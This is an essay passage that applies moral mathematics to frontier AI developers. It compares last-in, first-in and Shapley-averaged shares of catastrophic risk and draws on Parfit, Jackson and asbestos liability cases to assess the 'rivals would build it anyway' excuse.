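With 50 careless laboratories, a pandemic within the year is almost certain, so a fifty-first raises the chance of at least one by only about 0.03 percentage points. But it adds 0.12 to the expected number of leaks, as the first did, because pandemics can happen more than once. The excuse that rivals would build it anyway is therefore strongest for harms that can happen only once, such as extinction.

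The critic first reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, each should add between a tenth and a third of the total risk, far too much to be acceptable. After a reader offered the three-developer example, the critic conceded that this was too simple. When any one developer would be enough to cause the catastrophe, their contributions overlap, so each adds less risk, and similar technology increases the overlap. The critic also noted that extra developers make competition fiercer, which raises the risk each one adds.

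### Dividing up the blame

When any one of several firms could cause a harm on its own, there are at least three ways to measure how much one of them contributes. One can treat it as the last to join and measure how much risk it adds when the others are already present. One can treat it as the first, with no others present. Or one can average the risk it adds over every order in which the firms could have joined, which gives the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley.

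The three developers could join in six orders, and each developer comes first in two of them, second in two and third in two. Each developer's average share is therefore (72 + 14.4 + 2.9)/3, or 29.8 points.

| How to count a developer | Share of each, in percentage points | Sum of the three shares |
|---|---|---|
| As the last to join | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| As the first to join | 72 | 216 |
| Average over all orders | 29.8 | 89.3 |

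Only the averaged shares add up to the total risk of 89.3 percent, which makes them attractive for dividing a bill, such as a levy to pay for safety research or a fund for victims. A regulator that charged each developer its last-in share would collect less than a tenth of the expected damage, while one that charged first-in shares would collect 2.4 times too much.

The average is a misleading guide to one firm's decision. If a developer stops and the others carry on, total risk falls by 2.9 points, whatever the developer's averaged share. The average can also have the wrong sign. Suppose only the first firm to arrive matters, and a cautious firm carries a 10 percent risk while each of its two rivals carries 20 percent. The cautious firm lowers total risk by 3.3 points when it joins them, but its averaged share is plus 0.6 points. This is because the average includes the orders in which the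 cautious firm joins first and adds 10 points to a world with no AI developers, a situation the firm can't choose.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described this mistake in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth volunteer is ready. A man who joins as one of the four can claim a quarter of the credit, or 25 lives. But if he leaves his place to the fifth volunteer, the miners are still rescued and he can save ten other people by himself. If he joins the rescue because 25 is more than ten, those ten people die.

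So a firm should base its decision on how much its choice would change total risk, including through any effect on its rivals' behaviour. The argument about rivals is right to use this measure.

A regulator should not necessarily use the same number. It can bind all three developers at once, so its decision should depend on the effect of the whole rule. If it exempted every developer that adds less than three points, it would exempt all three and leave the total risk at 89.3 percent.

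In his chapter, Parfit also warns against judging blame only by the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference, yet both acted wrongly. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

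If all three developers reached the dangerous level and a catastrophe followed, that group would include all of them. A developer that failed to reach the level would not be in the group, even though it had taken the same gamble. Blame for the gamble must therefore rest on something else, such as what the developer knew and how careful it was.

Frank Jackson, another philosopher, disagrees with Parfit about whether the individual acts wrongly. In his example, a line of cars is moving too fast, and any driver who slowed down alone would cause an accident. The drivers together are doing wrong, but each of them is right to keep up. This is a good defence of a developer if stopping alone would make the world more dangerous, as Anthropic claims a pause would. It is no defence of a developer whose restraint would merely achieve little. In the three-developer example, the one that stops lowers the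 risk by 2.9 points.

When people can do good only by acting together, Parfit says each should take part if they believe enough others will. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the same form, but its condition is much stricter because it requires strong evidence about all of them.

Courts have faced a similar problem with workers who breathed in asbestos at several mines. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company could truthfully claim that he would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. An AI company that weakened its existing safeguards to match a rival might be in a worse position than the mine owners, because it could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the danger.
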